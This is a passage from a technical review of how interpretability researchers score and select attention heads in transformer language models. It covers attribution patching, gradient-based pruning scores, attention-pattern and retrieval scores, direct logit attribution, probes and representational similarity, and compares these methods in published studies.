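A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so estimating the effects of all heads in one direction takes the equivalent of four forward passes per prompt pair, however many heads the model has. In GPT-2 small, that is 1/36 of the compute needed to patch each head. For GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold reduction when each head is scored separately at every position of a 100-token prompt.

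Gradient estimates still require a choice between noising and denoising. In the earlier example where the metric is $z^2$, the head changes $z$ by $m$ and its surroundings change it by $b$. The exact denoising effect is $2zm + m^2$, and the estimate is $2zm$. The exact noising effect is $2zm + 2mb + m^2$, and the estimate is $2zm + 2mb + 2m^2$. Both estimates are off by $m^2$, whatever the value of $b$, because a linear estimate misses the curvature along the head's own change. The noising estimate still includes the interaction effect $2mb$.

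The two gradients sometimes pick out similar heads. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, ranked heads in models that process images and text, and found that the top heads were largely the same with either gradient. Their target metric was the activity of an internal feature for a spatial relation, and their corrupted run replaced the image with an average embedding. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply the same approximation to edges, so their scores rank connections rather than heads.

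### Saturation and integrated gradients

The linear estimate can be badly wrong where the metric levels off. Suppose the metric is $1 - e^{-a}$ and a patch lowers $a$ from 3 to 0. At $a = 3$ the metric is 0.95 and its slope is only 0.05, so the estimated change is $-3 \times 0.05 = -0.15$, while the true change is $-0.95$. If the patch instead raises $a$ from 0 to 3, the slope at the starting point is 1 and the estimate is about three times the true change.

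| Change in $a$ | True change in metric | Estimate from one gradient | Average of five gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | −0.95 | −0.15 | −0.94 |
| 0 to 3 | +0.95 | +3.00 | +0.94 |

Nanda considers overestimates less of a problem than underestimates, because exact patching of the top-ranked heads will reveal them. A head whose effect is underestimated may never be checked this way.

The target metric can also cause saturation. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the log probability of an answer can saturate, while most patching effects are linear and additive in the logits. This is another reason to prefer the logit difference.

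Nanda found the estimates good for head outputs but poor for the whole residual stream on IOI in GPT-2 small. This is partly because of LayerNorm, which rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer uses it. Doubling the stream makes no difference after rescaling, so the gradient along the stream's own direction is zero. But a patch that replaces the entire stream moves it a long way in that direction. One head's output is usually a small part of the stream and points mostly in other directions.

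Integrated gradients repair saturation by averaging the gradient along the path between the two activations. With $\delta = h(x) - h(x')$, the denoising effect is

$$Y(x'; h(x)) - Y(x') = \delta^\top \int_0^1 \nabla_a Y\big(x';\, h(x') + \alpha\,\delta\big)\, d\alpha$$

This is an identity, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. A computer approximates the integral with a sum. In the example, gradients at $a$ = 2.7, 2.1, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3 are enough to give −0.94.

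Integrated gradients need a forward and backward pass for each point on the path. This is pointless for a single head, because an exact patch takes only one run. The method can save compute only if many heads move along the path together, but then it no longer estimates the effect of patching each head alone. Suppose two heads contribute $a$ and $b$ to a metric of $1 - e^{-(a+b)}$, and both contributions are 3. Setting one to zero lowers the metric by only 0.05, because the other head keeps it at 0.95. Setting both to zero lowers it by almost 1, and integrated gradients assign half of that to each head. This helps to reveal redundant heads, but 0.5 is a bad estimate of the effect of removing either one alone.

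### The pruning score of 2019

Gradient scores for heads predate the term "attribution patching". In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) asked how many heads a trained model could do without. They studied BERT, fine-tuned on the MultiNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and an English-to-French translation model with 16 heads in each attention layer.

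They multiplied the output $h_k(x)$ of each head $k$ by a mask variable $\xi_k$, so that a layer's attention output became $\sum_k \xi_k h_k(x)$. Setting $\xi_k$ to 1 leaves the head alone, and setting it to 0 deletes it. The score measures how sensitive the loss $L$, the error that training minimises, is to the mask:

$$I_k = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_k}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,h_k(x)^\top \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial h_k(x)}\right|$$

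The second form follows from the chain rule. It is attribution patching with the head's output replaced by zero, since the output then changes by $-h_k(x)$ and the absolute value removes the minus sign. Computing the score takes one forward and one backward pass per example, as in a training step.

Michel and colleagues found it crucial to take the absolute value of each example's contribution before averaging. A head that lowers the loss by 1 on half the examples and raises it by 1 on the other half then scores 1, rather than scoring zero and being deleted as useless. However, the score can't distinguish helpful heads from harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues also average absolute values when they estimate effects, although the true effect they want to estimate is the absolute value of the average, which is zero in this example.

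In the last step, Michel and colleagues divided each score by the Euclidean norm of all the scores in the same layer. This layer normalisation is unrelated to LayerNorm. If one layer has two heads with scores of 3 and 4, and another has two heads with scores of 0.3 and 0.4, both pairs become 0.6 and 0.8. The order within each layer stays the same, but the tenfold difference between the layers disappears. A study that ranks heads across the whole model can therefore select different heads from the same gradients if it skips this step.

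Before using the score, Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time and measured the effect directly. In the translation model's encoder, only 8 of 96 removals significantly changed BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations (p < 0.01). With 96 tests at this threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result. Four of the eight removals raised BLEU. The full model's BLEU was 36.05, and no single removal in the encoder lowered it by more than 0.53.

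They then pruned heads in steps of 10%, starting with the lowest gradient scores. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% without a noticeable drop in performance, which fell sharply beyond that. The translation model tolerated only this much pruning even though nearly all its encoder heads were dispensable when removed one at a time.

Pruning by gradient score also worked better than pruning by the measured effect of removing each head, even though the gradient score is an approximation. The removal effect was measured in accuracy, which changes only when an answer flips, while the gradient of the loss can reflect small shifts on every example.

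Michel and colleagues repeated the single-head removals on a second test set for each model, with text from a different domain, to see whether the same heads mattered. They found a correlation above 0.5 between the effects on the two sets and took this as evidence that the most important heads are "universally" important, which is a strong claim to base on two test sets per task. With a correlation of that size, many heads could still rank differently on the two sets. The correlation is also between removal effects, not gradient scores.

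The scores are also useful only in a trained model. In the first two epochs of training a smaller German-to-English model, pruning reduced performance in proportion to the share of heads removed, as if all heads were about equally important. From the tenth epoch on, pruning up to 40% of heads left 85–90% of the original BLEU score.

### Two later gradient scores

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, apply integrated gradients to the attention pattern. They scale all the attention weights in one layer of BERT from zero up to their normal values and average the gradients over $m = 20$ steps. If $A$ holds the layer's attention weights, $A_k$ holds those of head $k$ and $F$ is the probability of the right answer, then

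$$\text{Attr}_k = A_k \odot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(\tfrac{s}{m}A\big)}{\partial A_k}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The result is a matrix with one number for each pair of tokens. The head score is the largest entry, averaged over 200 held-out examples. A head with one decisive connection therefore outranks a head that spreads the same total effect over many.

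This score is closely related to the 2019 one. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so using a single step and replacing the maximum with a sum gives the same product of output and gradient, except for the sign and the use of a probability instead of the loss. Using 20 steps for each of BERT's 12 layers takes 240 forward and backward passes per example, more than the 144 runs needed to remove each head in turn, but it also gives a score for every attention connection. The path also passes through attention weights that don't sum to one, which never occur in normal use.

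In pruning tests on four datasets, Hao and colleagues found their score competitive with Michel and colleagues' score. The gap was clearest on MultiNLI with only 10% of the heads left, where accuracy was about 60% with Hao and colleagues' score and about 40% with the other. The task has three possible answers, so 40% is not far above guessing. Hao and colleagues' scores for individual heads correlated strongly between datasets with similar tasks, but the top heads for judging sentiment differed from those for comparing two sentences.

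*Greedy-Gnorm* (Guo and Sheridan, 2026) scores heads with gradients but does not use them to estimate the effect of patching. It computes the gradient of the size of the model's output with respect to each head's query, key and value weights, averages the norm of each of the three gradients over a set of sentences, and multiplies the three averages. It then removes the head with the lowest product and recomputes the scores for the remaining heads, because their gradients change each time a head is removed. BERT kept 90.08% accuracy with about a fifth of its heads, compared with 96.82% before pruning. The method did better than random removal and than a score based on how concentrated each head's attention is.

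This formula contains no replacement activation, so the score measures sensitivity to small changes in the weights and doesn't estimate the effect of any particular intervention. If a head always puts nearly all its attention on one token, its softmax is saturated and the query and key gradients are close to zero. The score is then close to zero too, even if the model depends on the information the head moves from that token.

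### Estimated and exact effects in Llama-3.1-70B

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, tested attribution patching on a model large enough to make the approximation useful. The model had to continue abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next element is B. They scrambled the pattern in the corrupted prompts, replaced one head's output at the last position with its average over clean prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They computed this rise exactly and also estimated it from gradients for each of the model's 5,120 heads.

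| Comparison of estimated and exact scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | .983 |
| Spearman correlation | .60 |
| Overlap of top-20 sets | 95% |
| Overlap of top-50 sets | 90% |
| Overlap of top-150 sets | 91% |

The two top-20 sets shared 19 heads, and the Jaccard indices for the three set sizes were about 0.90, 0.82 and 0.83. Two sets of 20 drawn at random from 5,120 heads would share 0.08 heads on average.

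A Pearson correlation of .983 and a Spearman correlation of .60 are compatible because Pearson correlation depends mostly on the few heads with large effects. Suppose 100 heads had effects of about 1 and the other 5,020 had effects of about 0.01. The squared effects would add up to about 100 for the first group and about 0.5 for the second. If the estimates are right for the 100 large heads, the Pearson correlation will be close to 1 even if the small effects are estimated poorly. Top-k overlap also leaves out the thousands of weak heads, while Spearman correlation gives them as much weight as the strong ones.

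The Spearman correlation of .60 shows that the estimates also contained a fair amount of information about the order of the weaker heads. If they had placed the top 150 heads correctly and shuffled all the others at random, the correlation would have been only about .09. The order of the weaker heads is still too unreliable for pruning the weakest heads first. The correlation of .983 does not show that the estimated effects have the right size, since doubling every estimate would leave it unchanged.

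Pinier and colleagues then used attribution patching in 16 other models, but they note that a check on one model doesn't establish the same accuracy elsewhere. Still, across all 17 models, removing the 12.5% of heads ranked highest by attribution patching lowered accuracy by an average of 42.6 percentage points more than removing the same number of random heads, although the random heads did not come from the same layers.

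### Looking for the heads that the estimate misses

High overlap on one task doesn't show which heads will be missed on the next. Kramár and colleagues looked for such false negatives in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored each head's query, key, value and output separately at every token position and compared the estimates with exact noising effects. Attribution patching found the largest effects with less compute than the other shortcuts they tried, which patch groups of components together. However, it missed some important effects for two reasons.

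The first is attention saturation, mainly in queries and keys. If a single key varies, the attention weight $p$ follows an S-shaped curve with slope $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. For a patch that moves the weight from 0.99 to 0.01, the gradient gives an estimated fall of only 0.09. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention weights exactly after the patch and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. The correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together, and it removed most of the false negatives they found among attention components in Pythia-12B on a prompt about a city and its country. It does not help when the patch changes a head's output and the saturated attention is in a later head. It could therefore still underestimate the effect of an S-inhibition head, which acts by redirecting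 the attention of the name movers.

The other cause is cancellation between a head's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a head raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, at −0.99, the estimated total falls to 0.01. Kramár and colleagues disrupt the cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. This correction matters less when researchers average over many prompt pairs, because near-perfect cancellation tends to be specific to one pair.

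Even with both corrections, Kramár and colleagues use the estimates as a filter. They patch the highest-ranked components exactly, in descending order, which removes false positives. To look for components the filter missed, they patch random subsets of the remaining ones and compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the plausible size of a missed effect. The test assumes that the effects of components roughly add up, so it is least reliable for groups of heads that can compensate for one another.

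## Scoring heads without intervention: attention patterns, output contributions and probes

Observational scores come from an unmodified run, in which the researcher records where each head attends, what it writes, or what information its output contains. Ablation and patching instead change a head's output, and most gradient scores estimate the effect of such a change. One forward pass per prompt provides the observational measurements for every head, so they usually take far less compute than patching. However, a head can do something conspicuous without affecting the target metric.

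### Attention patterns

The simplest pattern score measures how much a head attends to the previous token. If $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$ in a text of $n$ tokens, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_{i,\,i-1}$$

A head that puts all its attention on the previous token scores 1, while one that spreads its attention evenly over the current and all earlier tokens scores about 0.04 on a text of 100 tokens.

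The induction score measures a more specific pattern. When a token appears for the second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measure this on a random sequence of 50 tokens followed by a copy of itself:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{50} A_{50+i,\;i+1}$$

Position $50+i$ holds the second copy of token $i$, and position $i+1$ holds the token that followed the first copy. $S$ is divided by the total attention, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and averaged over 1,000 random sequences. Random tokens prevent a head from scoring well just by following grammar or common phrases.

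*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by this copying behaviour, because they are much harder to identify from the weights of large models with MLPs. The definition leaves out heads that do something similar with inexact matches. Luger and colleagues, who compute the induction score on ordinary text, describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that matches rhymes. It attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. The score also misses heads that match words across languages or match opposites.

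Attention patterns show which position a head attends to, but by the middle layers a position can hold information about other words. In one text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position, which the tokens alone would not have suggested. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

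The retrieval score combines attention with the model's output. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a short answer, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked the model to find it. They count a needle token as copied by a head if the model is generating that token and the head's largest attention weight falls on the same token in the needle. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copies, then

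$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Only the position of the largest weight matters, so a head that puts 30% of its attention on the right token can score as high as one that puts 99% there.

Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, using three sets of needles, 20 text lengths and 10 needle positions. They called any head that scored above 0.1 a retrieval head. About 3% to 6% of heads passed this threshold, and 45% to 73% scored zero. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses essentially the same definition.

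Despite the word "copies", the score only measures whether a head attends to the token the model outputs, and another component may have produced that output. Wu and colleagues therefore masked the highest-scoring heads and tested the models on new needles. With 50 of these heads masked, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50, while masking random heads did much less damage. This is good evidence that high-scoring heads matter for retrieval, although the random heads may not have come from the same layers.

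### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution measures how much a head's output directly adds to the target metric. The final residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs, and the model applies a last LayerNorm and then a linear map to convert it into logits, so the logit difference splits into one term per component.

For the IOI prompts, let $u$ be the vector that converts the normalised stream into the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Let $h_k$ be the output of head $k$ at the last position, and let $\sigma$ be the number by which LayerNorm divides the stream in that run. The head's score is

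$$\text{DLA}_k = \frac{u^\top h_k}{\sigma}$$

LayerNorm's other operations are linear apart from a constant, so they can be folded into $u$ and a bias term. If $u^\top h_k = 6$ and $\sigma = 4$, the head contributes $6/4 = 1.5$ to the logit difference. If the total is 3.5, everything else contributes 2.0.

Direct logit attribution measures a causal effect, since subtracting $h_k$ from the final stream while keeping $\sigma$ fixed would change the logit difference by exactly the attributed amount. But it leaves out any effect that passes through later components. An S-inhibition head's score therefore excludes its effect in redirecting the name movers. The name movers' own scores include their full direct contribution, even though backup heads can replace them.

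The score therefore favours late heads, as denoising does. As with zero ablation, a head can also score highly by writing the same vector on every prompt. Replacing $h_k$ with its deviation from the head's mean output removes that constant part.

### Probes on each head's output

A probe is a small classifier or regression model that predicts a label from a network's activations. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) trained probes to find heads related to telling the truth, so that it could shift their outputs and make a language model more truthful. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, describe the selection procedure as follows:

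1. Run the model on correct and incorrect answers to a set of questions, and save each head's output $h_k$ at the last token.
2. For each head, train a logistic regression $p(\text{true} \mid h_k) = \text{sigmoid}(w_k^\top h_k + b_k)$.
3. Rank the heads by their probe's accuracy on validation examples and keep the top $M$.

For each selected head, the method then computes the direction from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. It adds a multiple of this direction to the head's output while the model generates text. This intervention comes after the selection, so it doesn't affect which heads are chosen.

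High probe accuracy shows that the label can be recovered from the head's output, but not that later layers recover it. Miao and colleagues used the method with 48 heads as a baseline for their own steering method. The three models scored 1.9 to 2.8 percentage points lower on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with the 48 heads steered than with ordinary few-shot prompting. This is only weak evidence against selecting heads by probe accuracy, because the method was designed for truthfulness and Miao and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method.

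Miao and colleagues also looked for heads with information about the errors in DeepSeek-7B-Chat's confidence. They trained a separate probe for each of the model's 960 heads to predict the gap between each answer option's ideal probability (1 for the right option, 0 for a wrong one) and the probability the model assigned to it. Instead of linear probes, they used small neural networks with four hidden layers.

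The $R^2$, the share of variance that the probe predicted, was 0.085 for the best head and 0.022 on average. Only 82 heads exceeded 0.05. Miao and colleagues ranked the heads by $R^2$ and found that it took the top 526, or 55%, to reach 80% of the summed $R^2$. The top 48 accounted for 15.8%, about three times an even share. Selecting only those 48 would have left out most of the measured signal, and the list alone would not have shown this.

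The 526 heads may carry overlapping information. If 100 heads all carried the same signal, it would take 80 of them to reach 80% of the summed $R^2$, although any one would be enough to make the prediction. The low scores may also be due more to the target than to the heads. When Miao and colleagues trained linear probes on up to 100 principal components of the whole residual stream, even the best groups of layers scored only 0.06 to 0.07. No small group of heads stood out on this score, but because nobody removed any heads, the result doesn't show how many the model needs to answer the questions.

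### Representational similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether a head's output is similar for prompts that have something in common. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, used it to look for heads that represent a concept, such as "opposite of", in the same way however the prompt presents it. They wrote 50 prompts for each combination of seven concepts and three formats (open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice), 1,050 in total. For each pair of prompts $p_i$ and $p_j$, they computed the cosine similarity of the head's outputs and compared it with a label:

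$$S_{ij} = \cos\big(h_k(p_i),\, h_k(p_j)\big), \qquad D_{ij} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{same concept}\\ 0 & \text{different concepts}\end{cases}$$

The head score is the Spearman correlation between $S_{ij}$ and $D_{ij}$ over all pairs.

For example, four prompts might present antonyms and translation each as an open question and as multiple choice. They form six pairs, two of which share a concept. If the head's outputs are most similar in those two pairs, its score is 0.83, the maximum here because $D$ has so many ties. If the outputs are most similar in the two pairs that share a format, and the same-concept pairs come third and fourth, the score is 0.

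A probe can succeed by using a single faint direction in a head's output, whereas RSA gives a high score only if the concept shapes the overall similarity between outputs. RSA is therefore a stricter test of what a head mainly represents, but it still doesn't show whether the model uses that representation.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Wu and colleagues found that high-scoring heads mattered, but observational scores do not always pick out the same heads as interventions. The best-studied comparison concerns in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →". Induction heads and function-vector heads were both proposed as explanations. The summed outputs of function-vector heads form a vector that can make the model perform the task when added to a prompt without examples. Researchers find these heads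 by their average indirect effect, which they measure by patching each head's average output from normal prompts into prompts with scrambled examples.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by each of the two scores in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two sets shared no heads in seven models and 5% to 15% of their heads in the other five. Finding no shared heads is weaker evidence that the sets differ in small models, because the top 2% contains so few heads. In the smallest model, which has 48 heads, it is a single head.

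Yin and Steinhardt then mean-ablated heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks they had not used for scoring. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy, but some of those heads also had high function-vector scores. When they kept the top 2% of function-vector heads intact, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably.

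The induction score had identified heads that mattered for a different measure of in-context learning. Earlier work had measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that metric, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as the models grew.

In most models, function-vector heads had induction scores at around the 90th to 95th percentile. A shortlist of the top 10% of heads by induction score would therefore probably include many of them, while the top 2% contains almost none.

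*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) shows that the choice of text can hide a connection between a head's attention pattern and its effect. In GPT-J, the heads with the largest causal effects attended mainly to the answers in the examples, as an induction head might. But several heads with this pattern on task prompts did not show the induction pattern on random repeated tokens, so an induction score computed only on such tokens would rank them low.

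### Concept-vector heads

Opiełka and colleagues call the heads with the highest RSA scores concept-vector heads. They compared these heads with function-vector heads, selected by activation patching on the same concepts and formats. The table shows how many heads the two top-k sets shared, and how many two random sets would share on average.

| Model | Heads | Shared in top 20 | By chance | Shared in top 100 | By chance |
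|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 | 0.4 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 0.1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 4 | 0.5 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5,120 | 1 | 0.1 | 13 | 2.0 |

The paper concludes that the two kinds of vector consist of different heads. This is true of the highest-ranked heads, but the top-100 sets share about three to seven times as many heads as chance would predict. Some of this extra overlap may arise because both methods favour heads in similar layers.

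Concept-vector heads can still influence the model. Opiełka and colleagues built prompts that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of English-to-French translation, then added a vector to steer the model towards antonyms. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave "sweet" a probability of 2% without a vector. A function vector from English open questions raised that probability by 56 percentage points, and a concept vector from the same questions raised it by 49. When the vectors came from multiple-choice prompts, the concept vector still raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points, but the function vector mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points.

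The function vector encoded the format as well as the concept. Across concepts and models, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when they didn't, so the better list of heads depends on the purpose. RSA therefore found heads with a causal property that the patching scores had not revealed. Even patching from one format into another selected the function-vector heads again.

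### Heads that resemble human brain activity

Pinier and colleagues scored heads by how closely their outputs resembled human brain responses, using EEG recordings of people completing the same abstract patterns as the models. For each pair of the eight patterns, they measured how much the brain responses differed and how much the head's outputs differed. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of differences is the head's brain score.

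Across 17 models, the correlation between brain scores and patching scores averaged .017 and never exceeded .077. This alone is weak evidence that the two scores are unrelated, because eight patterns form only 28 pairs, so the brain score is probably noisy, and noise pulls correlations towards zero.

Pinier and colleagues ablated heads in order of each score and compared the loss of accuracy with that from ablating random heads. At the worst point, ablating heads by brain score reduced accuracy by 12.8 percentage points more than ablating random heads, on average across the models. The difference was 20.7 points for an RSA score based on the abstract pattern, and about twice that for the patching score. Brain-like heads therefore contributed to accuracy, but far less than the heads selected by patching.

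Nine of the 20 most brain-like heads in Llama-3.1-70B attended mainly to the element that occurs only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. People also tended to look at that element, which is the correct answer in this example. Removing the 800 heads that most resembled these "novelty heads" did less harm than removing 800 random heads, even though their attention pattern makes them seem like obvious candidates for producing the answer. Accuracy fell from 71.5% to 63.5%, whereas removing random heads typically lowered it to below 50%.

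Another group of heads attended to repeated elements. Removing 130 of these heads lowered the model's task accuracy by 5.5 points, yet a probe could still identify the pattern with 100% accuracy from the outputs of later heads with high RSA scores.

### Equally focused heads with different effects

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. It examines the 54 heads that move information between columns, three in each of 18 layers. It measures how focused each head is by the entropy of its attention, scaled from 0 (all attention on one place) to 1 (an even spread).

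The first-layer heads L0H0 and L0H2 were about equally focused on a dataset where the model had to compute $a \cdot b + c$ from three columns. Both had an entropy of about 0.22, so a ranking by entropy would have treated them as nearly equivalent. Ablating L0H2 had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of any head with index 0 or 1 in any layer, while ablating L0H0 had almost no effect. The same contrast appeared on a second dataset, but both datasets were synthetic, so the example shows only that focused attention is not sufficient for a large ablation effect.

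### A single-pass score that performs as well as patching

Some observational scores may do much better. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) scores heads by how far they depart from their average behaviour. The method predicts a head's output in a given context from how strongly the head attends, on average, from one type of token to another. The deviation is $z - \hat z$, where $z$ is the actual output and $\hat z$ is the prediction. It is large when the head attends to unusual places for those tokens, or when the information it moves depends strongly on the context.

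Adler and colleagues selected heads by the size of this deviation and used the deviations as function vectors. They report transfer accuracy comparable to selection by causal mediation, using only one forward pass. This is the best evidence here that a good observational score could replace patching for a particular purpose. The two methods may still have selected different heads, since different sets can produce equally useful vectors. On a general corpus, the ranking also picked out heads that track position or content, so a high deviation alone doesn't tie a head to a particular task.

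### Moving a computation to another prompt

One response to these disagreements is to require several kinds of evidence at once. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether this is enough to say that a head carries a particular computation. He used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, and five kinds of short problem: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. He asked four questions:

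1. Does ablating the head damage this kind of problem more than the others?
2. Can a linear probe read the kind of problem or the operation from the head's output?
3. After ablation, does restoring the head's original output on the same prompt repair the damage?
4. Does inserting the output into a prompt that asks for a different operation make the model perform the original one?

The clock-time problems in Qwen show that the first three can succeed while the fourth fails. Ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, equivalent to dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other kind of problem was 0.486. For the leading head, L0H0, restoring its original output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage.

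Quirke then took the head's output from a prompt that asked for addition and inserted it into a matched prompt that asked for subtraction. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but inserting an output from a different subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The second output carried no instruction to add, so the patch must have disturbed the model in a more general way than by partly transferring addition.

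In the paper's table of representative cases, eight heads or sets of heads passed the first three tests, but all failed the fourth. In some cases the patch did almost nothing, in others it pushed the answer in the wrong direction, and in the rest a control had an effect similar to the patch's.

The negative result is limited because Quirke ran the transfer test with full controls in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type. Each problem type had 25 items with fixed templates, and some transfer results lack confidence intervals. More importantly, he could not check that the test would detect a transferable attention-head state, because he had no known example in these models. A known function vector raised success from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but it failed to override an explicit instruction. In a small artificial model, a related intervention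 did override the instruction for one of three training seeds, but the other two gave no usable test.

A head that fails the transfer test can still be essential for keeping track of the numbers in a problem, even if it doesn't determine whether they are added or subtracted. The test checks the stronger claim that a head carries the operation itself. Quirke's results suggest that this claim needs more support than a successful probe and evidence that the head is necessary.

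### From observation to intervention

Observational scores are most useful when an intervention follows. In a model with 5,120 heads, testing only the top 5% by an observational score reduces the number of patched runs per prompt pair from 5,120 to 256. In *AttentionInfluence*, Hua, Wu and colleagues (2025) computed retrieval scores in a 1.3-billion-parameter language model on 800 synthetic examples, masked the top 5% of heads together, and measured the relative increase in loss on each document of a large corpus. They then used the documents with a large increase as extra training data for a bigger model. Like any test of a whole set, this measures the heads' combined effect, not the effect of each one.

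A shortlist is a safe way to save compute only if it includes most of the heads that matter. The induction score might work as a loose first filter for function-vector heads, but resemblance to the novelty profile would be a very poor filter for the pattern task. Researchers can check a shortlist by patching every head in a smaller model, or a random sample of the heads it left out.

Unlike an ablation score, an attention pattern also lets researchers guess what a head does. A large drop after ablating L5H5 shows that the IOI answer depends on it, while its attention to the token after the first "John" suggests how. Such a guess can be too narrow, as with the line-width head. Luger and colleagues examined another Claude Haiku 3.5 head, one that earlier work had studied as the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. In a broad dataset, none of the examples that activated the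 head most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head also copied relevant content in dialogues and sentiment classification, and the researchers' best guess was that choosing an answer is one case of this more general behaviour.

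## Turning scores into a set of heads

After scoring every head, a researcher has to decide how many to keep and how to treat those with large negative scores. These decisions alone can change which heads a study reports. Most selection rules also use scores measured one head at a time, although the selected heads are supposed to explain the behaviour together.

### Where to cut off a ranking

Top-k selection fixes the number of heads in advance. Sets of equal size are easy to compare, but the method returns k heads regardless of how many matter for the behaviour.

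A threshold lets the number of selected heads vary. It can be a fixed value, like the 0.1 cut-off for retrieval heads, or it can depend on the spread of the scores, like Zhang and Nanda's rule of two standard deviations from the mean. When the threshold depends on the spread, one head's score can affect whether another head qualifies. Suppose 140 heads score 0 and four score 1. The mean plus two standard deviations is 0.36, so all four pass. If one of the four scores 10 instead, the threshold rises to 1.77 and the other three fail, although they still score 1.

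A cumulative-effect curve measures the joint effect of ablating several heads. The researcher ablates the top head, then the top two together, then the top three, and so on, and keeps the shortest list whose effect reaches a target or the point where the curve flattens. Miao and colleagues instead added up individual scores, counting the heads needed to reach 80% of the summed $R^2$. Even with a cumulative-effect curve, individual scores usually determine the order in which heads are added.

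### Heads that oppose the behaviour

Each rule can use signed scores or absolute values. The table lists the noising scores that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured for seven IOI heads, with a running total from the top.

| Head | Group | Noising score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| L9H9 | Name mover | 0.29 | 1.50 |
| L10H2 | Backup name mover | 0.05 | 1.55 |
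| L11H2 | Backup name mover | −0.36 | 1.19 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | −0.47 | 0.72 |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.83 | −0.11 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | −1.36 |

Among these seven heads, signed top-3 selection keeps the first three rows, while absolute top-3 selection keeps L10H7, L8H6 and L11H10. A signed threshold of 0.2 keeps two heads, and an absolute threshold of 0.2 keeps six. The running total peaks after three heads, so a rule that stops at the peak leaves out every head with a negative score.

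Absolute values are better for explaining a mechanism, provided the researcher also reports the sign. But a head can have a negative score without writing against the right answer, as the name mover L9H6 does.

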